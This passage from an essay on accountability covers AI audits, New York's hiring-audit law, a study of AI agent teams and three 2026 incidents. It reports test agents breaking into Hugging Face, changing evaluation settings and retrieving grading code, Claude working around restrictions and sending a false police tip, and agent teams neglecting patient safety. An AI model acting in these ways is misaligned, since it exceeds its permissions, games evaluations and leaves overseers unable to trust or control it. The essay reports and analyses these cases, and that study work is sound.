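How a company describes its AI may matter too. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports an experiment by Wiles and others, who gave 1,261 managers and executives documents with planted errors and counted 813 of the responses as reliable. Some participants believed the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, others from a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. The labels made little difference overall, but managers whose companies already treat AI as an "employee" monitored the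 AI team member's work 16 percent less than the unnamed tool's and relied more on other people to catch what they missed. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to companies, so companies that treat AI as an employee may differ from the others in other ways.

Outside the laboratory, some people say they check AI's work because they expect a challenge. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a sales and marketing lead says that even when AI output seems correct, they research it to find references "to defend what it has outputted". This fits the finding that people prepare for an audience whose questions they can't predict, but it is one person's account of their own habits. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, should give a more direct answer because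 it varies whether people forecasting product demand are accountable for an AI tool's errors. It runs until December 2027.

### Face analysis companies after a public audit

An organisation can also face questions it did not invite. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products had their highest error rates on women with darker skin. The paper published the error rates and named the companies.

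Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, added two products to it, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Product | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
| IBM | 34.7 percent | 17.0 percent |
| Microsoft | 20.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 percent |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 percent |

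The products of the three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal in little more than a year, while those of the other two, Amazon and Kairos, were about as bad in 2018 as the first three had been in 2017. This is good evidence that the audit changed the products, but the comparison wasn't an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may also have been improving from a worse start. The retest also used the same photographs, so a company could have raised its score by tuning its product to them.

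No regulator was involved and nobody paid a fine. The auditors could test the products without the companies' permission because anyone could buy access to them, and the results were simple enough for journalists and customers to understand. The companies could also fix the fault by retraining a model. The audit would probably have had less effect if the fix had meant giving up a profitable product. The lower error rates also did not settle whether the police, for example, should use face analysis at all.

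### Why few employers posted their hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

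For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to applicants from 13. Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the others broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has no tool that the law covers.

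That uncertainty comes from the law's design. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and don't have to publish their reasoning or tell the city if they decide they are exempt. A company whose recruiters nearly always follow a tool's ranking can say that the ranking is only one factor among several.

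The incentives also favour not publishing results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation. An employer with unflattering figures might worry much more that rejected applicants would use them in a discrimination lawsuit. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer could post a very unequal result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

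Enforcement depends mainly on complaints, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

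These studies measure whether employers published audits, not whether they hired more fairly, so they cannot show what effect the published audits had. They do show how a duty to give an account can fail before anyone gives one. Local Law 144 lets employers decide whether they owe an account, and applicants and the city rarely have enough information to dispute that decision. In the face analysis audits, by contrast, outsiders decided whom to examine and published the results themselves.

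### Teams of AI agents

People in groups may each leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found something similar in AI agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model.

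In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed for treating only 14.

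Teams made worse choices than single agents. With the model Mythos Preview, a team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Each coder on a team had done its own part, but transcripts from Mythos Preview show that teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients and, if they did discover it, to try to fix it.

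Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles. Its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent in place of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
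| Group chat for the team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead brought teams slightly above single agents on average, although it did not help Opus 4.1. On the news task, it barely helped by itself. Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and on the sepsis task neither did telling each of the eight coders that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

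The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in the table. Why they did so is less certain. On the sepsis task, the gap between single agents and teams shrinks from 24.1 points to 3.9 after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. That fits diffusion of responsibility, but those behaviours were not randomly assigned, and on the news task they explain little of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models and used another Anthropic model to classify the transcripts.

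The safety lead had the authority to change any file, including those written by other coders. The invented bank's head of lending is also named as responsible but cannot change or suspend the scoring model, so naming someone may help the bank less than it helped these teams. Nobody asked the safety lead to explain its work, so it was responsible but not accountable. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for giving one party both the duty and the power to act, but it does not test whether AI agents behave differently when they expect to be asked about their work.

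### Three cases from AI companies in 2026

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI companies, but three cases from 2026 can show how far each attempt at accountability got through the steps of account, questions, judgement and consequence.

In a voluntary risk report, Anthropic claimed that as of July 2026 its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers did not intend. The evaluation group METR assessed the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If that is right, the risk will grow as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out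 misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have reached that judgement. The review carried no consequences of its own, because METR cannot fine Anthropic or delay a model, and it depends on the company's agreement for access. The review may still have an effect through Anthropic's board, its customers or lawmakers, but after a few weeks it is too early to tell. Anthropic's next risk report will be better evidence, because readers can check whether it addresses METR's criticisms.

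OpenAI's case began in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

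OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI had taken enough care. California raised that question on 16 November, when it sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). No court has ruled on these allegations. Unlike METR, a court can order a company to hand over documents, decide whether it was at fault and impose a remedy. But a judgement may take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved long before then.

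The third case went wrong at the first step. In July, during Anthropic's own use or testing of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and could not have questioned Anthropic, because they did not know its model had sent the tip. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026). California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents probably would not have helped, because it covers only critical incidents.

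On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other actions Claude took on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

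| Step | METR's review of Anthropic | Hugging Face break-in | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Risk report, with extra examples for METR | METR's report and OpenAI's own statements | About two months late |
| Questions | From METR, with Anthropic's agreement | From METR, and now from California | None until Anthropic reported the tip |
| Judgement | The report is "far from adequate" | No ruling yet on whether OpenAI was at fault | The police called the delay "unacceptable" |
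| Consequence | METR cannot impose any | Depends on the lawsuit | Anthropic chose to suspend internet access |

The clearest change in conduct came in the Philadelphia case, where nobody outside the company had ordered it. The published facts don't show why Anthropic made the change. It may have expected criticism from the police, the public or the government, in which case the prospect of being held to account changed its conduct, or it may simply have been fixing a fault its engineers had found.

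Kun cites the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who argues that accountability itself includes only one sanction, a penalty for failing to give an adequate answer. On that view, the two months of silence deserve a penalty more than the false tip does. The effect of such a penalty would also be easier to study than that of most others. If companies had to record when each incident happened, when they detected it and when they told the people affected, researchers could check whether delays shortened after a deadline with fines took effect.
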